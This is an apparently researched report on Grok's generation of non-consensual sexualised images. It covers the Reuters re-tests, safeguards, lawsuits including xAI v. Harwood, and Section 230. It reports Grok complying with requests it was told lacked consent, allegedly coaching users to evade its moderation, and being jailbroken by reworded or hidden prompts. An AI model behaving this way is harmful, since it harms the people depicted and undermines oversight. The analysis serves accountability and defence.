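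Officials mostly welcomed the changes. The British regulator Ofcom called them "a welcome development", and the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General, one of 35 that wrote to xAI that month, acknowledged that the measures appeared to have reduced the volume but wanted assurances that they would last.

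If the safeguards worked, they would also have worked three weeks earlier, when Musk announced the edit button. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the total at about three million sexualised images. AI Forensics found that such images fell from around half of Grok's images to under a tenth by mid-January. If the Center's total had been lower by the same proportion, Grok would have posted about 2.4 million fewer. This is a very rough estimate, because the two groups used different definitions and the trend may have been fading anyway. Even if the safeguards caused only half of the fall, xAI could have prevented more than a million of these images by launching the button with the safeguards in place.

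### The Reuters re-test

The nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the pictures were of friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. In one request, a reporter said the picture was of a friend's sister whose permission the reporter hadn't asked, and Grok put her in a purple bikini.

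| Dates in 2026 | Prompts | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in mid-January, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. These figures cannot show whether a warning made Grok less likely to comply, because they leave out how many of the refused prompts contained the same warnings.

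The Independent notes that Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in late January came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. With so few prompts, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The late-January result is more damaging to xAI than the earlier one, because the earlier prompts began on the day X announced its block, and a few may have reached Grok before the new measures were fully in place. By January 27 the measures were two weeks old, and Reuters had asked the company for comment five days earlier.

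Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the other 17, it gave no response, returned a generic error message, or produced pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. Some of these 17 failures may have resulted from safeguards and others from ordinary faults.

The reporters were testing Grok's chatbot replies. Reuters found that the public @grok account was no longer producing images on the same scale. X had therefore reduced the abuse in public, while the same company's chatbot still accepted the requests elsewhere. The public block also failed in some cases, which Fontana and colleagues confirmed in February and March. Still, it is hard to argue that xAI lacked the technical means, because it seems to have had a working restriction and applied it to only part of the product.

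The block by location is also doubtful. A reporter in London obtained sexualised images of a male colleague after telling Grok that the colleague would not want them. A British lawyer told Reuters that users in Britain who create non-consensual sexualised images can face prosecution. Perhaps xAI had not included Britain in its block, or thought that British law did not cover a picture of a man in a bikini.

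xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" when asked about the findings. It did not address detailed questions about Grok's sexualised images or say what it had changed between the two rounds.

### What the rival chatbots did

Reuters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. All three declined to produce any images and typically warned against non-consensual content. The Irish Examiner quotes ChatGPT's answer that editing a person's image, especially their clothing, without consent violates ethical and privacy guidelines. Meta, which also runs large social networks, said its AI tools would not comply with such requests.

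This comparison is the best evidence that a practical alternative existed, because three other companies were using one at the same time. It also counters the argument that Grok's results simply reflect the state of the technology.

The Reuters comparison has limits, though. Reuters doesn't say how many prompts it gave each rival. Its prompts also stated that the person hadn't consented, which makes a request much easier to refuse. People on X rarely mention consent when they reply to a stranger's photograph with a one-line command, and Reuters didn't report how the rivals would treat a request that left it out. A company might reasonably argue that its chatbot shouldn't have to guess about consent, but that argument doesn't cover Grok's responses to Reuters, because the reporters had told it there was none.

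Reuters also did not try to trick the rivals, and Mindgard's indirect prompt had worked on ChatGPT too. The closest comparison of how well the products resist determined attackers is FAR.AI's test. It found Grok 4.5 far easier to break than two of its rivals, but it covered only text answers about weapons and hacking.

### What Virginia's investigators found

Virginia's investigators tested Grok again shortly before the state sued on November 23, 2026. They got inconsistent results, according to Popular AI. The lawsuit alleges that Grok can still make non-consensual sexualised images, and that it "even advises users how to circumvent" its own moderation, as The Record quotes it. Claims Journal reports that the advice was to avoid the words that triggered the moderation.

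These are allegations in an unresolved case, and Claims Journal doesn't give the number of tests or the success rate. Inconsistent moderation could mean that Grok refused nine requests in ten or one in ten. But even refusing nine in ten would do little to stop a user who is willing to ask again.

If the chatbot did give this advice, it may have been guessing about its own filters, since chatbots often invent explanations of how they work, as Grok did after its antisemitic posts in July 2025. But users really have used the method of avoiding certain words, and telling the model not to coach people in it is one of the easiest safeguards to add. Such advice also weakens the complaint that users circumvented the guardrails, at least where they learned how from the operator's own chatbot.

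If the advice worked, any check on the finished pictures must also have failed, since rewording a request doesn't disguise the result. Either the check did not detect those pictures or the company had not set it to block them.

### The safeguards that critics say were missing

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked several industry-standard protections. Silverman lists adequate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a product before release), filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and effective monitoring of how people got past restrictions. Virginia alleges that the company deliberately "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users. A class action filed in California on January 23 likewise alleges that xAI knew of the danger and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

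The table gives a rough judgement of what each safeguard could have done about sexualised edits of real people.

| Safeguard | Against a plain request | Against deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Would have exposed the problem almost at once | Finds known methods, but few new ones |
| Rule in the system prompt | Stops many | Weak |
| Request filter | Stops most | Weak if it looks for words, better if it reads the whole thread and the pictures |
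| Output classifier | Stops most | The strongest of these, since disguised wording doesn't change the picture |
| Limit on public posting | Keeps the picture out of the thread | The same, but the user can post it elsewhere |
| Consent setting | Stops edits of protected posts | Forces the user to save the picture and upload it again |
| Monitoring of bypasses | Adds little | Shortens the useful life of each method |

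Testing would have needed no special skill. Nine journalists found the fault with ordinary sentences, and any employee could have typed "put her in a bikini" under a photograph before the button went live. But testing helps only if the company regards the result as a fault. If Virginia is right that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", xAI would already have known about them.

The antisemitic posts of July 2025 are a better example of what testing can do, because nobody suggests that xAI wanted them. The company simulated hostile threads afterwards, so it could have simulated them beforehand. A test of the planned release might still have missed the outdated instructions, which were included by accident. xAI would have had to test the live bot soon after each update. An automatic check could have alerted the company the same night instead of the next morning.

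A rule in the system prompt takes almost no effort to add and works immediately, but the model may fail to apply it when a prompt uses a story or a leading question. A filter on requests works even when the model doesn't follow the rule. It would have caught most of the short, repetitive commands of early January and all the Reuters prompts, provided it assessed the meaning of sentences rather than just matching words.

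An output classifier would have been the most valuable addition. In the Reuters test, comparing the result with the fully clothed original would have been enough to catch the violation. The same check would catch a series of small edits if it compared each result with the first photograph instead of the previous edit.

Limits on public posting address a different part of the harm. If Grok had sent an edited picture only to the person who asked for it, that person would have had to publish it from their own account, and many who were joining in with a public joke might not have bothered. The target would not have had a degrading reply under her own post, but the picture could still have circulated in private groups without her knowledge.

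Attorneys general asked for a consent setting that would cover @grok's replies to a user's posts as well as its edits, according to Caribbean Life. Such a setting doesn't depend on recognising sexual content, so rewording a request wouldn't get around it, although using a saved copy of the photograph would. Julie Yukari assumed that the bot would refuse to undress her, so she would have had no reason to look for a setting that turned editing off. A default that kept editing off until she allowed it would have protected her.

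When prevention fails, an operator can still remove the picture. Oregon says that nearly 30% of the 101 sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate identified in its sample were still public on X at least a week later. The Record reports that, according to the lawsuits, many images remained available at separate web addresses after X had removed the posts. Deleting an image file along with its post is routine work, however cleverly a user got the chatbot to produce the image.

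### The company's answer

SpaceXSI disputes that it lacked safeguards. In its November 23 statement, quoted by Silverman, it said "sophisticated classifiers" screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every output afterwards. It said it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok Imagine, and that it keeps adjusting its protections as their tactics change, takes action against accounts and notifies the police.

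In its statement, the company describes the system in the present tense and doesn't say when it introduced each classifier, so the statement doesn't show what was missing in December 2025. The company also says the protections are designed to refuse *explicit* images of minors or real people. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, and Grok produced none. Some of the pictures the reporters obtained may therefore have passed the company's filters because its rules allowed them. In that case, better detection would not have stopped those pictures, and the company would have needed stricter rules.

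The company's argument about evasion is stronger, and it gets stronger as its guardrails improve. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of every 1,000 requests for abusive pictures are plain and 100 are disguised, and that all of them succeed without safeguards. If safeguards then stop 95% of the plain requests and 20% of the disguised ones, 45 plain requests and 80 disguised ones still succeed. The total falls from 1,000 to 125, while the disguised share rises from 10% to 64%. In practice, some of the people who were refused would also learn to disguise their requests. SpaceXSI's description of the abusers as people who worked hard to get past its safeguards may therefore have been fairly accurate by November 2026, even though it was a poor description in January.

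## Can an operator pass responsibility to its users?

An operator can pass only part of the responsibility to its users. It can ban them, report them to the police and sue them for breaking its terms of service, and some of them deserve all three. But the terms are an agreement between the operator and the user, so they don't stop a stranger who appears in one of the chatbot's pictures from suing the operator. The operator would then have to try to recover its money from the user, who may be unable to pay.

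### What the companies say about their users

On January 3, 2026, after nearly a week of complaints about Grok's pictures, the X Safety account blamed users for prompting the chatbot to make CSAM. It reminded them they could lose their accounts and face legal consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", in a post that Maruf quotes in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

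Musk's rule treats asking Grok for illegal content as being as bad as uploading it, whether or not the user got around a guardrail. The comparison is loose, because somebody who uploads a file already has it, while somebody who tags Grok needs the company's model to make the picture. The rule also covers only illegal content, which leaves out many of the bikini pictures of adults. Even if the user is as guilty as an uploader, the company may also be at fault.

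In its statement of November 23, 2026, SpaceXSI goes further, alleging that users deliberately broke the terms and worked to get around the safeguards. If true, this helps the company as well as condemning the users, because it implies that the company had taken precautions. But the statement, which Silverman quotes at length, concerns sexual content involving minors and "explicit images of real people made without their consent". Like Musk's rule, it does not cover many of the bikini pictures.

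Meta has used a milder version of this argument. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that its testers had drawn Meta's chatbots into sexual role-play, including through accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and unrepresentative, but it also took extra measures against people willing to spend hours manipulating its products. Its objection was mainly that ordinary users would rarely see such output. That would have been a poor answer for Grok, whose users were requesting the pictures publicly and in large numbers.

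### What users agree to

People who tag Grok on X are under X's terms. The April 2026 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) covers the separate Grok app and website and expressly excludes Grok on X.

X announced new terms on December 16, 2025. They took effect on January 15, 2026, the day after X announced its block on edits of real people. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says the changes were meant to "better reflect" users' responsibility for what they create, including prompts and outputs. The new terms also add prohibitions against interfering with X's services. They make users responsible for content they "provide, create, post, or otherwise utilize", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms.

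The New Year wave therefore happened under the older terms. X presents the change as a clarification, so it would presumably argue that users were already responsible for Grok's outputs. A user could reply that X would probably not have added the words if the old terms had been clear.

Under xAI's terms, the user owns both the input and the output and accepts liability for both. xAI gets a perpetual right to copy, publish and adapt them. The terms forbid "manipulating" the service, but list this alongside reselling and reverse engineering, so the ban may be aimed more at competitors than at people who reword a prompt. A separate ban on interfering with the service's "safety systems" fits jailbreaks better.

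The terms also contain an indemnity clause, in which the user promises to cover the company's losses. It is supposed to work like this:

1. A person shown in a picture sues xAI.
2. xAI pays its lawyers, and perhaps damages or a settlement.
3. xAI demands the money from the user who asked for the picture.
4. If the user refuses, xAI sues for breach of contract.

The clause applies even if the user has done nothing wrong. The version xAI quotes in its lawsuit against a user, reproduced in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, covers any claim "in any way related to" a person's use of the service. The April 2026 wording differs but is about as broad. Read literally, the clause would make a user pay for a lawsuit over a harmless picture. xAI caps its own liability to the user at the greater of $100 or what the user has paid. Terms that make users responsible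 for outputs are common among AI companies.

Texas law governs xAI's terms and limits the indemnity. In Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that a company that wants somebody else to pay for its own negligence must say so specifically in the contract. Neither version of xAI's clause mentions xAI's negligence. If a victim won by proving that xAI had been negligent, a Texas court would probably not make the user pay for that negligence.

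### xAI v. Harwood

xAI sued one of its users on July 14, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas. The defendant is Terry Wayne Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina whom the police had already arrested. xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts between December 8, 2025 and February 18, 2026, and asked Grok to sexualise them, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

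It also alleges that he opened the accounts under false identities and "designed misleading prompts" to get around the safeguards. The company says Harwood kept sending altered prompts after Grok refused. He had not publicly responded when The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* described the case that month.

If the allegations are true, Harwood deceived the company and circumvented its guardrails. xAI chose a case in which it says it has a record of the refusals.

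xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account, in which Grok recognised what Harwood wanted and turned him down. A camera can't do that. The company decides what Grok will decline, so it has some control over the result even when the user is lying.

xAI wants four things from the court:

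- a declaration that Harwood broke its terms
- damages, of an amount it hasn't specified, for what it describes as legal risk and harm to its reputation
- an order permanently barring him from the service
- an order that he pay its costs if his alleged victims sue it

The Next Web understood the suit to be the first of its kind, while Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, called it one of the first. The nearest precedent Tech Brew cited is Microsoft's 2024 suit against a group that allegedly stole access keys and hacked the company's image generator. Harwood's case differs because there is no evidence that he broke into anything. He seems to have typed requests into accounts that xAI let him open.

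xAI also says in the complaint that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline, and that the reports had led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, but the ratio isn't a fair measure of success because investigations take time and several reports can concern the same person.

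A bigger problem, according to Oregon's allegations and the center itself, is that investigators can't use most of the reports (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Techdirt describes a lawsuit in which a victim alleges that xAI reported the original photograph of her but none of the thousands of images Grok had made from it. She also alleges that the company didn't respond when the police asked for those images and the user's IP address.

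The company had brought at least three federal suits against users by late November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Harrison Dupré mentioned the Harwood suit on November 24 but reported no ruling in it.

### Whom the contract binds

When a stranger uploads someone's photograph to the Grok app, the person pictured may never have dealt with xAI. The people in Harwood's photographs did not agree to whatever he agreed to simply by being photographed.

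Many people depicted on X do have accounts there, and the companies have tried to use their own terms against them. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York over sexualised Grok images of her. Musk's company countersued almost immediately, claiming that she had broken its terms, which require people to bring such disputes in Texas, as Fortune (2026) reported. In August 2026 it was still asking a Texas court to let its case against her proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

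In a similar dispute in San José, four people are suing xAI over sexualised images, and xAI wants to move the case to Texas. Three of them use X, and xAI argues that they accepted its terms by clicking "Got it" on update notices and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers answer that xAI hasn't produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that one plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later revisions. Nobody alleges that the fourth plaintiff uses X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

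These clauses decide where a case is heard, not who is liable. They still matter because suing far from home is expensive and some judges may be friendlier than others. The law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that X's choice of courts was "a form of judge shopping".

In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send another case, a proposed privacy class action, to Texas. The judge ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms containing the clause, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

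The ruling could also affect the indemnity, because a user who never validly agreed to the terms never promised to cover xAI's losses. But a Texas judge doesn't have to follow the Californian ruling, and Harwood may have seen different screens. He also allegedly opened several accounts, which would have given him more than one chance to notice the terms. X has done better than xAI on this point. The company told the San José court that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's Texas clause. Goldman says that courts are inconsistent about updated terms and that much depends on how the screen looks.

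### Whether the user can pay

Even if an indemnity is valid, the company can recover only what the user is able to pay. A 67-year-old man facing eight criminal charges probably could not fund a large company's defence for long. Home insurance generally excludes deliberate crimes, so an insurer may not pay either.

Some users are children. xAI accepts them from the age of 13 if a parent agrees, and American courts generally let minors cancel their contracts. Silverman describes a Pennsylvania case in which a high-school boy allegedly used another company's app to make sexualised videos of five girls. An indemnity from such a user would be almost worthless to the operator.

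The case for passing responsibility to users is even weaker in the lawsuits by American states. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards to the public. It is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, which would come to $25 million for 10,000 violations. Harwood may have abused Grok, but he didn't write the company's advertising, so it would be strange to make him pay the penalties for it.

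xAI presumably knows that it won't recover much. The suit makes more sense as a warning to other users and as a way of showing judges and regulators that the company takes abuse seriously. Three suits are not many next to 52,222 suspended accounts, so the threat of arrest probably deters people more.

### What the company has to prove

xAI doesn't need to show circumvention in order to win its contract claim. Its terms forbid the sexualisation of children however a user brings it about, so a plain request that Grok fulfilled would also be a breach. The company nevertheless put Harwood's evasions at the centre of its account, and that invites questions about the safeguards he is supposed to have evaded.

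Harwood's lawyers could ask how many times Grok refused him, what he changed before it complied, and why the refusals didn't lead the company to suspend his accounts. According to xAI, he went on uploading photographs for ten weeks. If, early in that period, Grok refused requests to undress a child, the company had a clear warning and could have acted on it without a better model.

Those answers would also interest the people suing xAI. Each refusal the company can prove makes Harwood look worse, but also makes it harder to explain why he still had an account. The Next Web describes his alleged method as rewording requests until something worked, which takes persistence but very little skill. If xAI stresses how determined he was, it may end up proving that an unskilled user could get past its guardrails by repeatedly trying.

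It is "still a little hazy" what the safeguards were, according to Tech Brew. Virginia alleges that xAI published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and stating that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage, AsiaOne reports. Such a line can have innocent reasons, since people in their late teens can be adults and many adults call themselves girls, but it looks reckless in an image generator that also offered a "spicy" mode. Virginia also alleges that users openly traded jailbreak prompts and that the companies were slow to respond.

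Harwood's case is also awkward for Musk, who wrote in January 2026 that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. xAI now says Harwood's activity began in December 2025. Musk may well not have known about it, but if so, either the company's monitoring missed it or nobody told him.

### Should companies go after their users at all?

An operator has a good case for passing responsibility to its users. A person who receives several refusals and keeps rewording a request for sexual images of a child knows what he is doing. He chose the child and the photograph, and he can hardly complain that the software eventually produced the images. The company may be the only party that can connect the prompts, the pictures and the account, so if it kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, more offenders would go unpunished.

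Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, thinks this suit is wrong in several ways, although he has long argued that users, rather than platforms, should be liable for what users do on a platform. He couldn't recall a platform suing one of its users for using its tools. Musk had promoted the trend himself, and xAI's complaint leaves out the company's part in building and promoting the tool. Masnick also found no sign that any of Harwood's victims had sued xAI, so it isn't clear what there is to indemnify.

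His most important objection is that xAI's argument, if it works against Harwood, could also work against a user who broke a minor rule or embarrassed the company by publishing a jailbreak. The argument rests on a breach of xAI's terms, which forbid much more than crime. xAI says it sues "when necessary", but that is only a promise to use good judgment.

In Harwood's case, the Musk objection is weaker than it looks, because a joke about bikinis doesn't give anyone permission to make sexual images of children. The objection is stronger for people who copied the trend with pictures of adults, but xAI's best-known suit isn't against one of them.

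Criminal law doesn't depend on the terms of service. South Carolina has charged Harwood with three counts of second-degree and five counts of third-degree sexual exploitation of a minor. Harrison Dupré notes that sexualised deepfakes of children are also illegal under federal law. In the Pennsylvania case, prosecutors charged the student with harassment and offered him a diversion programme, so the consequences can vary widely.

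For pictures of adults, the main federal law is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of a real adult without consent, including one made with AI, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The act covers nudity and sexual acts, so most of the bikini pictures fall outside it. It also applies to whoever publishes the image, and on X the @grok account posts it. A prosecutor could argue that a user who tags the bot publishes through it, but a court would have to accept that argument. Musk's warning that prompting counts as uploading may therefore describe X's own penalties but not criminal law.

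Prosecuting a user can also delay a claim against the company. In San José, xAI has asked the judge to pause the victims' lawsuit while related criminal proceedings continue.

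## Does American law treat the output as the user's speech or the company's?

American law can treat the output as both. The main statute, Section 230, protects an online service from most lawsuits over what other people post, but not over content that the service helped create. A company has a good claim to this protection when its chatbot only repeats a user's words. It probably loses the protection when the model writes or draws the part that breaks the law, even if a user asked for it. Few courts have ruled on generated content, and the most relevant decision, from March 2026, was about advertisements rather than a chatbot.

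### Whom Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a year after a New York court ruled in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy that an online service was the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated them. *Unmoderated and Unhinged* (Leonard, 2026) recounts that Congress feared the ruling would lead companies to stop moderating altogether.

To get the protection, a company has to show three things:

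1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website or social network.
2. The lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. The information came from "another information content provider".

X is plainly an interactive computer service, so disputes about Grok are mostly about where the information came from. *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (Villanueva, 2026) explains that Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. One post can therefore have several providers, and the company may be responsible in part even if a user is responsible for nearly all of it.

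A literal reading of "in part" would remove the protection from a site that corrected a spelling mistake, so courts needed a way to decide which contributions count.

### The material contribution test

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set the leading test in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com in 2008. The site matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter searches. Housing groups sued, alleging illegal discrimination.

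The court held that a website helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com had done so by requiring answers to discriminatory questions. But it kept its immunity for discriminatory remarks that some users wrote in an open "Additional Comments" box, because the site had not told them what to write.

The opinion gives an example that fits image editing well, in which the amount of editing matters less than whether it makes the content unlawful. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's libellous message stays immune, but one who deletes the "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork" loses immunity, because the deletion makes the message libellous.

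A company that loses the immunity can still win the case. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws didn't apply to choosing a roommate, so Roommates.com had not broken them.

### What the courts decided in 2026

In Bouck v. Meta, investors who lost money in a penny-stock scheme advertised on Facebook and Instagram alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tool, Advantage+ Creative, to generate some of the false text and images. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court in northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording "without the inspiration from the scammers", but called the wording "still the creation of Meta".

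In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) writes that the ruling can be read to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model produces, as opposed to text it copies word for word. On the same day as the ruling, Seeborg dismissed a similar case, Suddeth v. Meta, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. Section 230 protected Meta there because the scammers alone had created the unlawful content.

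The ruling in Bouck was narrower than the quotations suggest. The judge had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that he made no findings of fact. According to the passage quoted by the law firm Finnegan, Meta would have lost its immunity only if the evidence supported the allegations. Seeborg dismissed the case on June 11 for a different reason, before the evidence was tested. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write false statements that led people to buy shares, the claim was really about securities fraud, which federal law barred the investors from bringing under state law. Another judge in the district dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July.

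The ruling doesn't bind other courts. In August the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the status of generated output as "an issue of first impression", one that courts have yet to settle. It also cites Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), in which the same district court found that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. An operator can therefore use AI to remove content without becoming the author of that content.

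An appeals court may not answer this question for years. On August 10, 2026, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that it had no jurisdiction over Meta's immediate appeal after a lower court refused the company Section 230 immunity. A company in Meta's position generally has to go through the rest of the lawsuit before it can appeal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to*, criticised the ruling because it exposes small services as well as large ones to long and expensive cases. The ruling helps people suing over Grok in California, since xAI can't stop a case for an early appeal whenever it loses on Section 230. It also makes companies more likely to settle, and the appeals court never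 decides the question in cases that settle.

### Four kinds of reply

The table applies the Roommates.com test to four things a bot might do. The answers are predictions for cases where the result is unlawful.

| What the bot does | Where the unlawful part comes from | Would the company be immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a user's text | The user | Probably |
| Edits a user's photograph as asked | The user describes it and the model draws it | Probably not |
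| Adds unlawful detail that nobody asked for | The model | Almost certainly not |
| Follows an instruction hidden in someone else's post | The hidden text, the model or both | Only if it mostly copies |

The repeating game on Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example of the first kind. If a user had made Tay repeat a libel, the user would have written all of it, just as users of Roommates.com wrote their own comments. Microsoft's failure to filter the libel wouldn't have changed this, because Section 230 protects decisions about what to block. Microsoft's position would have been weaker if Tay had added that the accusation was true.

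Editing a photograph is a harder case. Suppose a user replies to a clothed woman's photograph and asks Grok to show her naked. The photograph is lawful and the request contains no picture of her body, so the model draws the part that makes the result unlawful, much as the editor did by deleting "not". The company could argue that Grok is no more an author than ordinary photo-editing software, because the user chose the victim and described the result, but Seeborg rejected much the same argument from Meta about its advertising tool. It is also harder to call the picture the user's own speech because the user doesn't see it until the company's account has posted it, whereas the scammers in Bouck could presumably look at an ad before they paid to run it.

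The company doesn't lose its immunity every time its chatbot edits a user's content. If a user uploads a libellous poster and asks Grok to brighten the colours, the edit isn't what makes the poster libellous.

When the model adds the unlawful part without being asked, the company has little basis for arguing that it came from someone else. Jess Asato says that SpaceXSI has admitted to such additions in her London case, and an American plaintiff who proved the same would have a strong answer to Section 230. Villanueva cites a comparable case, Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, in which a company processed public records and allegedly introduced errors. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Section 230 didn't bar the claims. The addition has to help make the content unlawful, though, so putting a sunset behind an already libellous picture wouldn't be enough.

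Under Section 230, "another information content provider" can be the person who planted a hidden instruction, not only the user who tagged the bot. In the "Grokking" advertising scam, the scammers supplied the malicious link, so the company could reasonably claim immunity for repeating it. But if hidden text told Grok to accuse a named person of a crime and Grok made up the details, Grok would have written the libel. Section 230 also protects *users* from liability for other people's content, which should help someone who innocently asked Grok about the post.

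Villanueva applies the same distinction to Grok's fact-checks. When a user posts a fake war video and another asks "@Grok is this true?", X is probably immune for hosting the video. Grok's answer is separate information, so X may not be immune for it. If the answer just points to other people's reporting, X can call Grok a neutral tool, but that is much harder to argue if Grok writes its own verdict.

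### When manipulation helps the company

A user's manipulation helps the company under Section 230 if it shows that the user supplied the unlawful content, as when the user tricks the bot into posting a sentence the user dictated. Manipulation that only gets a model past its refusal training doesn't show this, because the model still writes the answer.

Clever manipulation can weaken the company's claim that the output is the user's speech. Mindgard's indirect prompt got around the guardrails, but the model supplied the nudity and gore. A user who openly describes every detail of a picture contributes more to its content than one who gets the same picture with a vague prompt. The company may therefore have a better argument about authorship against a user who asked openly and in detail than against a skilled jailbreaker.

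But manipulation can help the company with another part of the test. Roommates.com protects sites that offer neutral tools and don't encourage illegal content. If Grok refused a user several times before complying, the company could cite the refusals as evidence that it had discouraged the request. This argument would be weak for the New Year images, since Grok often complied at once and Musk had joined in the bikini trend.

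The operator's own instructions matter here too. Crowell & Moring advise companies that want immunity to avoid prompt design, rewrites and default settings that steer outputs according to their content. By that standard, Grok's July 2025 instruction to match the tone of a thread was risky. (Whether a user's misuse excuses a company that designed its product badly is a separate question.)

### Is the model an author or a tool?

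Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who helped write Section 230, told Gizmodo in January 2026 that the law doesn't protect chatbots "for content they generate" (*Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass When It Comes to Deepfake*). He was responding to the Grok images. His view carries some weight because he knows what the law was for, but courts interpret the text Congress passed in 1996, which his statement can't change.

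Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who drafted a model statute on intimate images, argues from the text of Section 230. According to The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*, she accepts that both the user's prompt and the AI's work go into the picture, but says that "some kind of contribution or development" by the company is enough. That standard is slightly looser than the Roommates.com test, which requires the company to contribute to the illegality. The difference hardly matters for a fake nude, because the model adds the nudity.

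Leonard compares the model to a person. If one user asked another to make an illegal sexual image, both would be liable, and he sees no reason for a different result when a large corporation's software makes it. The comparison works well for authorship but less well for blame, since a person who makes such an image knows what it shows. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, was more cautious in Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities*, saying only that immunity "does not automatically apply to X".

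Some scholars think the statute does cover generated output. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises an article by the lawyer Louis Shaheen, who argues that chatbots are interactive computer services and that their outputs come from users' prompts. He also found that courts have tended to resolve doubts in favour of immunity. Veronica Arias of the University of Pennsylvania argues that the platform can't be the speaker because all the content, including the model's training material, ultimately comes from third parties.

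Older cases about search engines give this side some support. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search result showed his name right after the words "indecency with a child". The words came from a different case on the same list of court decisions, and Google's software had joined them to his name when it cut the text. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune, so automatic editing doesn't necessarily make a company the author, even when the result is misleading.

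But Google had shown text that already existed, in its original order. A model that draws a fake nude of a woman produces something that was in neither her photograph nor the request. Daily Journal similarly says the claim that chatbots only "remix" their training data should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information was never in that data. Arias's argument also goes too far, because human writers learn their words from other people too, and what they write is still their own.

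Shaheen's argument about prompts is better, because a long and precise prompt can determine most of the output, but the statute's words "in part" remain an obstacle. Shaheen himself thinks the broad immunity he finds is harmful and would limit it to companies that take steps to prevent harm. Under such a rule, which Congress hasn't enacted, circumvention would matter a great deal, because a company with good guardrails would stay protected when someone got past them.

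There is also a practical argument for immunity, which is that a company that risks a lawsuit over every bad output may refuse many lawful requests, including political satire of real people. This is a serious concern for text, where almost any sentence about a living person could be libellous. But it is a poor reason to protect sexualised edits of strangers' photographs, which a company can refuse without giving up much of value.

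### St. Clair v. xAI

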